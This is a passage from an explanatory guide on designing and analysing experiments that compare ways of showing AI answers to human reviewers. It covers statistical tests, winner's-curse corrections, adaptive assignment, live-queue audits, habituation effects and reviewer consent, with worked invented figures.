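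The displays fail this test with a margin of 6 cents per answer. Mistakes cost 0.6 cents more per answer with quoted sources than with the critique, but the 90% interval runs from 9.2 cents less to 10.4 cents more. If the true costs were equal, the company would need about 400 reviewers and 1,000 answers for an 80% chance of showing that the difference is within the margin.

A non-inferiority test has a margin on one side only, so it suits limits on harm such as the company's 2-point limit on added overreliance. Quoted sources reduced overreliance by 21 points, and the upper end of the 90% interval is a 13-point reduction, so they clearly meet the limit. The rationale increased overreliance by 6 points, with an interval from a 2-point decrease to a 14-point increase. It fails the non-inferiority test because the interval extends above the limit, but it would pass a test that rejected only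 displays shown to be worse than the control.

Spotify uses both kinds of test. Schultzberg and colleagues use "guardrail" to mean a measure that must stay within a margin. They show that guardrails need no correction for false alarms, because a change must pass all of them, so adding more gives it no extra chances to be accepted. But adding guardrails makes rejecting a good change more likely. With ten independent guardrails, each with 80% power, a harmless change has less than an 11% chance of passing them all. A team with one success measure and two guardrails should design each test for about 93% power to have at least an 80% chance of accepting a good change.

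The company's experiment could not support even one strict guardrail. If a display had no effect on overreliance, the experiment would have only about an 11% chance of proving that the effect was within 2 points. The company can instead check whether the estimated effect is within that limit, and require proof only for faults that could injure someone.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

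The display that scores highest in an experiment usually does so partly by chance. If all four displays were equally good, the one with the highest average would appear about 2.2 points more accurate than it was. If just two displays, quoted sources and the critique, were equally good, whichever scored higher would be overestimated by about 1.2 points.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes two forms of this bias and links them to regret. If the true accuracy is 78% with the critique and 77% with quoted sources, but the experiment gives 77% and 79%, the company chooses the sources. The 79% estimate is 2 points above the true accuracy with the sources and 1 point above the true accuracy with the critique, the better display. The 1-point difference between these errors is the regret from choosing the wrong display.

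Which error matters depends on how the company will use the number. Berman and colleagues find that uncorrected averages work well for choosing a display, since regret depends only on which display the company picks. A correction may help if the company wants to predict how the winner will perform. One such correction, cross-fitting, picks the winner with one part of the data, estimates its performance with another, and then swaps the parts. In the simulations by Berman and colleagues, it reduced bias best when the treatments were similar. But corrections make estimates noisier, sometimes so much that the company can no longer tell whether the winner beats its existing version. Cross-fitting also leaves part of the bias in place if the company splits only the reviewers, because both halves still judge the same answers.

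Another correction, shrinkage, pulls each estimate towards what earlier evidence suggests. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) presents a version for online experiments and notes that the bias grows with the noise in the data. The company could start from Haag's average benefit from explanations, about 1.2 points, and assume that true gains vary around it with a standard deviation of 3 points. Its estimates would then fall from 9 to 5.0 points for quoted sources and from 7 to 4.0 for the critique. Quoted sources would still rank first, but their true gain would probably be less than 9 points.

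### Running a fresh confirmation test

The most reliable way to remove the effect of luck from the winning variant's result is to test that variant again with new reviewers and new answers, and to report the second estimate by itself. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence that when social and behavioural studies are repeated, the effects are typically less than half their original size. The company should plan this second test from the start and skip it only if too little depends on the result to justify it.

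The second test needs only the arms the decision depends on. With two arms and the same amount of work from 48 reviewers, each arm gets 960 judgements instead of 480, and the standard error for cost falls from 5.9 to 4.6 cents.

The company can decide whether the test is worth running by comparing its cost with the loss it might prevent. Paying 48 new reviewers $36 an hour for two hours each would cost about $3,500, and bonuses would add about $300. Paying two checkers the same wage to spend five minutes each on every one of 400 new answers would add $2,400, for a total of about $6,200.

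If employees could handle the extra rewriting, the critique would still be an option. Choosing quoted sources instead would then have an expected loss of about 1 cent per answer, or $3,800 a year at 1,000 answers a day. Even a perfect test could save no more than that in the first year, so the company shouldn't pay $6,200 for one. At 10,000 answers a day, a test could save up to $38,000 and would probably be worthwhile.

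Choosing quoted sources over the bare answer is a safer decision. The sources cut the cost of mistakes by 23.7 cents and add 7 cents in reading and production costs, so they pay for themselves if at least 30% of the measured reduction is real. The company should still run a confirmation test before publishing the size of the gain or making a commitment that is hard to reverse, such as a long contract for a search service.

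### Looking at the results early

A company that checks its results halfway through and stops if they look good is more likely to get a false alarm. For a single comparison, testing at the 5% level both halfway through and at the end raises the chance of a false alarm to 8.3%. Ten such checks raise it to about 19%.

Planned interim looks avoid this by using stricter thresholds. Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule for two looks, a single comparison must reach a ratio of 2.80 at the halfway point or 1.98 at the end. Comparing three displays with the control would require even stricter thresholds. The company could take its first look after 24 reviewers, using every second reviewer in each of the four orders, so that every answer is judged twice in every arm.

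Stopping early makes the winner's bias worse. At the halfway point, the standard error for accuracy is 4.2 points, so a display would need a measured gain of about 11.8 points to pass. If quoted sources truly raised accuracy by 9 points, the experiment would stop early about a quarter of the time, and every estimate from those early stops would be too high.

Looking early for harm is easier to justify. In simulations by Schultzberg and colleagues, the tests for harm and data quality ran ten times during the experiment, with suitable corrections, while the tests for success ran once at the end. The guidelines for AI trials also recommend watching completion rates and suspiciously fast responses throughout, and setting the thresholds for pausing in advance. Someone outside the team that will choose the display should do the monitoring. The company's reviewers may all finish within a week, so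 stopping early for success would save little time, and one final analysis of success is enough.

### Giving more judgements to the leading displays

An adaptive experiment changes the assignment as results arrive, so that fewer judgements go to poor displays. The best-known method, Thompson sampling, assigns each display in proportion to its current chance of being the best. Russo (2016) points out in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification* that this suits people who want good results during the experiment. Over time almost all the judgements go to the apparent winner, so it takes a huge number to establish that no other display is better.

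Russo's top-two version draws a plausible value for each arm from the current estimates, and the arm with the highest value is the leader. It then flips a coin and assigns the leader on heads. On tails, it repeats the draw until a different arm comes first and assigns that arm instead. With a fair coin, about half of the measurements eventually go to the best arm, and the rest go where they are most useful for ruling out the others. *Top Two Algorithms Revisited* (Jourdan, Degenne and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to any outcome with fixed upper and lower limits, which would include the company's cost of mistakes.

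Exploration sampling, developed by the economists Kasy and Sautmann, works in waves and so needs fewer updates. If p is an arm's chance of being the best, its share of the next wave is:

share = p × (1 − p) ÷ (sum of p × (1 − p) over all arms)

The company's assignments after a first wave might look like this.

| Arm | Chance of being the best | Share with Thompson sampling | Share with exploration sampling |
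|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted sources | 67% | 67% | 48% |
| Critique | 30% | 30% | 46% |
| Step-by-step rationale | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Answer only | 1% | 1% | 2% |

The leading variant never gets more than half of a wave. In *Policy Choice and Best Arm Identification*, Ariu, Kato and colleagues (2021) found errors in the original proof and used a counterexample to show that one guarantee, about how fast the expected regret shrinks, is false. They proved a replacement for a different measure of regret. These guarantees concern experiments with very many waves, so the correction matters little to a company running two or three.

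The company has more practical reasons to avoid adaptive assignment. In a second wave of 960 judgements, the control would get about 20, only seven of them on faulty answers. That might be acceptable if the company only wanted to find the best display, but it also needs to know how much that display saves compared with showing no explanation. It could reserve a fixed share of the judgements for the control, but it would lose some of the efficiency of adaptive assignment.

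A second problem is that reviewers can improve with practice. Ariu and colleagues describe exploration sampling with a new random sample of people in each wave, but the company would probably have to use its reviewers again. If their accuracy rose by 5 points between two waves of equal size, the pooled averages would show a false gain of almost 3 points for quoted sources over the control, because about two thirds of the judgements on quoted sources would come from the second wave, compared with 8% of the control's. Comparing the arms within each wave would remove this false gain, but the comparison would be very imprecise with so few control judgements in the second wave.

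Having few reviewers also makes early results unreliable, especially if the program treats every verdict as independent. *Contextual Bandits in a Survey Experiment on Charitable Giving* (2022) warns that adaptive experiments may discard variants too quickly, and that very low assignment probabilities complicate later estimates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the analysis has to account for how the assignment changed, and that one established method requires knowing every assignment probability.

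Adaptive assignment suits the earlier task of shortening a long list of displays, because online participants are plentiful and each wave can use new people. For the main experiment with 48 reviewers, assigning the variants equally is simpler and safer.

### A decision rule written before the data

Spotify's rule releases a change only if at least one success measure improves significantly, every guardrail is within its margin, no measure is significantly worse, and no check finds a problem with the experiment itself. This puts the burden of proof on the change, which Manski would question. Schultzberg and colleagues reply that many teams at a large company run experiments without an expert in decision theory, so they need a standard rule based on familiar tests. The company has one decision to make and already knows what its mistakes cost, so it can use costs directly. Before the first reviewer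 starts, it writes down these steps:

1. Check the assignment records and the missing verdicts. If the software showed the wrong displays, or if the share of missing verdicts differs by more than 5 points between arms, repeat the experiment.
2. Remove any display with estimated overreliance more than 2 points above the control, and any display that would send employees more than 200 answers a day.
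3. Calculate the total cost per answer for the remaining displays and for the bare answer, including review time and production. Choose the lowest.
4. If a simpler option costs at most 1 cent more, choose that instead. The bare answer counts as the simplest option.
5. Run a confirmation test if the expected loss over a year is greater than the price of the test, or if the company plans to publish the result.
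6. Claim that a display improves accuracy only if it passes Dunnett's test.

In the invented results, the company rules out two variants at the second step: the rationale because it led to overreliance, and the critique because it would cause rewriting. Quoted sources cost $0.590 per answer and the bare answer costs $0.757, so the company adopts the sources. It can say that they improve accuracy over the bare answer, but not that they are better than the critique. If reviewers had needed 25 extra seconds to read the sources instead of six, the sources would have cost $0.78 per answer, and the company would have shown no explanation.

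## Testing explanations in a live review queue

The company chose quoted sources after an experiment with stored answers it already knew to be correct or faulty. In the live queue, new questions arrive every day and nobody knows which answers are faulty. Reviewers talk to one another and use the same display for months, and any faulty answer they accept reaches a customer. The company therefore tests quoted sources against the bare answer for nine weeks before giving them to all reviewers. Suppose it has 80 reviewers in eight teams and receives 1,000 answers a day.

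### What to assign at random

| Unit | What the software does | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Picks a display for each answer | Earlier displays hardly affect later verdicts | Every reviewer keeps seeing both displays |
| Reviewer | Gives each reviewer one display | Reviewers work separately | Colleagues may share what they learn |
| Shift | Changes everyone's display between shifts | The system can show only one version at a time | The same people work in both arms, and shifts differ |
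| Team | Gives each team one display | Colleagues share tips within teams | Few teams, so imprecise results |

Assignment by output gives the most precise estimate because every reviewer works in both arms, but it can give the wrong answer about long-term use. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) prove that the usual estimate is biased if results steadily improve or worsen as people see more of an algorithm's help. In one of their models, people's behaviour depends on a running average of how often they have recently had that help.

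Suppose quoted sources at first raise the share of faults caught by 21 percentage points, but reviewers who see them beside every answer start to skim, and the gain shrinks to 11 points. If a test shows sources for a random half of the answers, the running average of how often reviewers see them settles at about one half, and the gain shrinks by only 5 points. The test would then show a gain of 16 points, which is 5 points more than reviewers would gain if they always had sources.

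Assignment by reviewer avoids this problem, unless colleagues share what they learn. A reviewer who sees sources might tell the others that the model often confuses an opening date with the date of a related event. If the control group picked up a third of the benefit this way, a true gain of 21 points would look like 14. Assigning whole teams keeps such tips within one arm but greatly reduces precision. If lasting differences between teams make up just 2% of the variance, 2,000 verdicts from eight teams give only about as much precision as 330 independent ones.

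Assigning displays by shift means that all reviewers see the same display at any one time, but they carry habits from one shift to the next. Night shifts may also get different questions from day shifts. A company that has to assign displays by shift can pair similar shifts, such as two successive Monday mornings, and randomly choose which of the two shows the sources.

Routing can also bias the comparison. If supervisors send difficult answers to senior staff, and the sources arm has more senior staff, that arm gets harder answers. The company can prevent this by randomising twice. It first randomly assigns reviewers to displays, with equal numbers of senior staff in each arm. The software then sends each new answer to a random arm before anyone has judged its difficulty, and supervisors route it only within that arm. This also works for teams, if each arm has its own senior staff.

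The company assigns displays by reviewer because its reviewers mostly work from home and rarely discuss answers. It also keeps the same version of the language model throughout, or updates it in both arms at the same time.

### Checks before and during the test

The company first runs an A/A test, a trial in which both arms are identical. For two weeks, the software splits reviewers and answers as planned but shows everyone the answer without an explanation. Any large difference in rejection rates or review times points to a fault in the software, though chance will produce a significant difference about one time in 20.

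The company can use the same two weeks of data to test its analysis. It randomly splits the 80 reviewers in half 1,000 times and compares the halves each time. About 50 of the comparisons should be significant at the 5% level. If 300 are, the analysis probably treats verdicts by the same reviewer as independent.

Once the real test begins, the company checks that the arms have the planned sizes. Suppose it planned an even split, but the records contain 5,200 answers in the control and 4,800 with sources. The chi-squared statistic compares these counts with the expected 5,000:

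200² ÷ 5,000 + 200² ÷ 5,000 = 16

Chance alone would produce a value this large about once in 16,000 tests, so something has gone wrong. Perhaps the search for sources failed on 400 obscure questions and the software left them out of the records. If 120 of those answers were faulty and reviewers would have accepted 90 of them, measured overreliance with sources would fall from 43% to 33% because the hardest answers were missing. The company has to recover the missing answers or repeat the test. It can't delete 400 answers from the control instead, because it doesn't know which ones match. Because it checks the split every day, it should use a strict threshold, such as a p-value of 0.001, to avoid frequent false alarms.

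This test works because the software assigns answers to the arms at random. If reviewers instead took a new answer whenever they finished the last one, a display that took longer to read would receive fewer answers even if the software worked correctly. The company would then have to count the reviewers in each arm instead of the answers.

The company should next check whether the explanation reached the reviewer. For every answer, the log should record whether the sources loaded, how long they took to appear, and whether the reviewer opened them. People may leave an explanation unopened even when it matters. Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School, in which participants acted as loan officers and reviewed real applications for $10,000 loans. They often chose not to see why an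 AI system had rated one applicant as riskier than another, even though the explanation might have shown that race or gender influenced the rating. They skipped explanations more often when their bonuses depended on repayment. The company should test sources under its normal pay rules, since a different bonus could change how many reviewers open them.

The logs help interpret a disappointing result. If reviewers opened few of the sources, the company may need a better layout. If they read most of them and still missed the faults, it may need better sources. The main comparison still includes every answer in its assigned arm.

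Finally, the company needs limits for stopping the test because of harm. It writes these down before the test and gives someone outside the project the authority to apply them:

- If a reviewer accepts a fault that could injure someone, pause the display for that kind of answer until an expert has checked whether it contributed.
- If reviewers send employees more than 200 answers a day to rewrite for three days running, stop adding reviewers to the test and find out why.
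- If a weekly check shows significantly more faulty answers reaching customers with sources than without, return everyone to the bare answer.

With a one-sided threshold of 5% and eight weekly checks, the last rule would stop a harmless display about one time in six. The company can accept that because stopping only means going back to the old display. It should require stronger evidence to stop early for success.

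### When the truth arrives late or only for rejected answers

In the live queue, the company learns whether a rejected answer was faulty because an employee looks up the facts and writes a new one. It learns that an accepted answer was faulty only if a customer complains, perhaps weeks later. If it judged the displays by rejected answers alone, it could choose the wrong one. These figures apply the invented error rates to 1,000 live answers per display, 100 of them faulty.

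| Display | Answers rejected | Of these, faulty | Share of rejections that were right | Faulty answers sent to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 153 | 36 | 24% | 64 |
| Step-by-step rationale | 93 | 30 | 32% | 70 |
| Quoted sources | 147 | 57 | 39% | 43 |
| Critique | 207 | 63 | 30% | 37 |

Reviewers who see the rationale are right in a larger share of their rejections than reviewers who see the critique or only the answer, because they reject so few answers. But they also send the most faulty answers to customers.

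The remedy is to audit a random sample of accepted answers from every arm. Suppose each arm receives 10,000 answers over 20 days, and reviewers accept 8,470 in the control and 8,530 with sources. The company draws 1,000 accepted answers from each arm. Checkers who don't know which display the reviewer saw find 76 faulty answers in the control sample and 50 in the sample with sources. Reviewers in the control therefore accepted an estimated 7.6% × 8,470 = 644 faulty answers. Employees found another 360 among the rejected answers, so estimated overreliance is 644 ÷ (644 + 360) = 64%. The same calculation gives 43% with sources.

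Careful checking cost $6 per answer in the earlier experiment, so 2,000 audits would cost $12,000. The company can save money by auditing a larger share of the answers that are likely to be faulty, such as those on which the model had low confidence, as long as every accepted answer has a known, nonzero chance of being audited. Each audited answer is then weighted by the inverse of that chance, so an answer with a one in 20 chance counts as 20 answers. The company should also audit some rejected answers, because the employees who rewrite them make mistakes too. When an audit finds a fault in an answer already sent, the company should send the customer a correction.

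Complaints are still useful for finding rare harms, but both arms need the same amount of time to collect them. If the company counts complaints within 30 days, it should leave out answers less than 30 days old.

Some systems are designed to send only certain cases to human reviewers, so the correct decision may remain unknown for the rest. MIT Solve, which funds social ventures, describes one such tool in *Did AI Get It Right?*. The tool sorted applications into "Pass", "Fail" and "To Review", and staff had to decide only the last group. A team that evaluated such a tool on that group alone would never discover a promising application among the automatic failures, so it would need random samples from all three groups.

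### The MIT Solve experiment

MIT Solve had earlier taken part in one of the few field experiments to compare a language model's recommendation alone with the same recommendation plus a written rationale. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues randomly selected 48 of the 531 proposals submitted to a 2024 health equity competition. The screeners, 72 experts connected with MIT Solve and 156 community members, used five criteria to decide whether each proposal should go forward. Three criteria were objective, such as whether a prototype existed, and two were subjective, such as whether the quality justified a reviewer's time.

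GPT-4 recommended passing 20 of the proposals and failing 28. Each screener worked in two of three conditions, in random order: no recommendation, a bare recommendation, or a recommendation with its narrative. The setting only partly resembled daily work, because screeners worked in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes with a countdown of two and a half minutes per proposal. Everyone could open an AI-generated summary of the proposal, so even the human-only condition involved some AI.

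| Result | Human only | Recommendation | Recommendation and narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Agreement with the AI | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreement when the AI recommended failing | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |
| Passed although the AI recommended failing on subjective grounds | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

The narrative made a clear difference only for the subjective failures, where screeners were significantly more likely to follow the AI than with the bare recommendation (p = 0.006). These results show that the narrative influenced screeners, but not whether they chose better proposals.

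The team's conclusions about decision quality have changed between versions of the paper. In the early version described above, Lane and colleagues assessed quality only in a supplementary analysis of outside judges' ratings, where screeners with the bare recommendation chose better proposals than either of the other groups. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, later reported that both AI conditions outperformed human-only screening and that the narrative brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the newest version, in which the team concludes that bare recommendations improve decisions and narratives do not. The narrative also led screeners to reject more proposals that an expert panel would have advanced.

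In every version, the narrative increased compliance but did not improve on the bare recommendation. The versions differ on whether screeners did better with the narrative than with no recommendation, so the experiment isn't a reliable guide for a team choosing between a narrative and no AI. Wright also calls the 228 evaluators experienced, but 113 of them were undergraduates on a business course.

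The standard for judging screeners' decisions is the weakest part of the evidence. Nobody knows which proposals would have succeeded, so a "wrong" rejection means one that the experts disagreed with. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary, there were four experts. Their strictness alone could change which group of screeners appears more accurate. Suppose screeners' decisions were unrelated to the experts'. If the experts passed 40% of proposals, screeners who passed 57%, as they did with the narrative, would agree with them 48.6% of the time, compared with 46.4% for screeners who passed 68%, as they did without a recommendation. If the experts passed 60%, the rates would be 51.4% and 53.6%, so the more lenient screeners would appear more accurate.

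The AI could also have an unfair advantage by this standard. Its prompts included examples of MIT Solve's past screening decisions, so if the panel shared the organisation's preferences, people could match the panel more often just by following the AI. Because the AI recommended failing only 28 proposals, the finding on wrongly rejected proposals must rest on few cases.

Expert agreement is still a reasonable standard when the job is to apply an organisation's own criteria. A team that uses it should report how often the experts agreed and repeat the analysis on the unanimous cases. MIT Solve could better check whether its rejections were right by advancing a few rejected proposals at random and seeing how they fare in later rounds with judges who don't know about the rejection. The results would still measure success in the competition, not improvements in health.

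### First-week effects and lasting ones

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed how people's behaviour changes as they use it. Comparing the first week with the ninth isn't enough to measure this change, because reviewers gain experience and questions may get harder in the meantime. The solution is to have reviewers start and stop using the display at different times. In the full design, a new group starts and another stops in every period, but the company can use a simpler version with four groups of 20 reviewers. The following results for week nine are invented.

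| Reviewers' history | Faults caught in week nine |
|---|---|
| Never had sources | 38% |
| Had sources for the first time in week nine | 59% |
| Had sources every week | 49% |
| Had sources for eight weeks, then lost them | 34% |

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, which the company can calculate by subtraction:

- immediate effect = first-time users − never = 59% − 38% = 21 points
- habituation effect = continuous users − first-time users = 49% − 59% = −10 points
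- global effect = continuous users − never = 49% − 38% = 11 points
- skilling effect = former users − never = 34% − 38% = −4 points

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. New users still gain 21 points in week nine, so harder questions can't explain why continuous users gain only 11. Repeated use has reduced the benefit, and interviews might show whether reviewers have started to trust the sources too much or to ignore them. If an early loss were followed by an improvement instead, reviewers would probably need more training before they used the display.

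The negative skilling effect suggests that reviewers have become worse at working without sources. But with 20 reviewers per group, differences in skill between reviewers would alone give each comparison a standard error of nearly 4 points, so a loss of 4 points could easily be chance. The design also assumes that one reviewer's display doesn't affect another reviewer's decisions. If colleagues share tips, whole teams would have to switch displays at the same time.

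### Skill and vigilance after long use

Wang and Baiocchi call the evidence on whether AI help erodes people's skills "nascent". Short experiments have had mixed results. The medical trainees in the lung-scan study performed better on their own after using AI, while students who had used a chatbot for math problems did worse when they lost access. Neither result shows what months of reviewing would do to an experienced employee.

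Vigilance may decline even if skill doesn't, because careful checking becomes less rewarding as the AI improves. Suppose a thorough 30-second check costs the company 30 cents, and a missed fault costs it $10. If 10% of answers are faulty, the company spends $3 on checking for each faulty answer. If 1% are faulty, it spends $30, three times what a missed fault costs. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research that found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. Managers may then rationally drop human review, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Dell'Acqua's earlier model, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, similarly predicts that a better AI can lead to worse joint results because people make less effort.

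These arguments about incentives are a reason for the company to measure vigilance, but they can't be used to estimate how fast it will fall. The company can mix stored faulty answers into the queue, perhaps one in every 200, and track how many of them the reviewers catch. It should use natural faults that the reviewers haven't seen, and the software must stop those answers from reaching customers. To track skill, the company can give every reviewer a short test without explanations a few times a year. It should also keep a small control group after the launch, because without one it couldn't tell whether reviewers had become less vigilant or the questions had become harder.

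### What to tell the reviewers

Before the test, the company should tell reviewers in writing that it is comparing displays and assigning them at random. It should explain what the software records (including review times and whether reviewers open the sources), who can see those records, and how long the company will keep them. It should also say that it audits some verdicts and adds answers it knows are faulty to the queue. It doesn't need to reveal which answers these are or which display it expects to do better, but it should share the results afterwards.

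An employee may find it hard to refuse a request from a manager who sets their pay, so someone outside the management line should ask for consent, and managers shouldn't learn who declined. The company should promise not to use test results in appraisals, because a reviewer could otherwise get a worse appraisal for being randomly assigned a poor display. Reviewers who decline can keep the existing display, and the study should leave out their data. The company should ask for consent before it assigns displays, so that the assignment can't influence who takes part.

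A business can often change reviewers' screens without asking each reviewer for consent. If it studies named employees or publishes their results, however, it may have to consult staff representatives, meet data protection requirements or get approval from an ethics committee, depending on the country. Reviewers who know about the test may work more carefully than usual. That affects both arms, so the comparison remains fair, but error rates may be lower during the test than after it.
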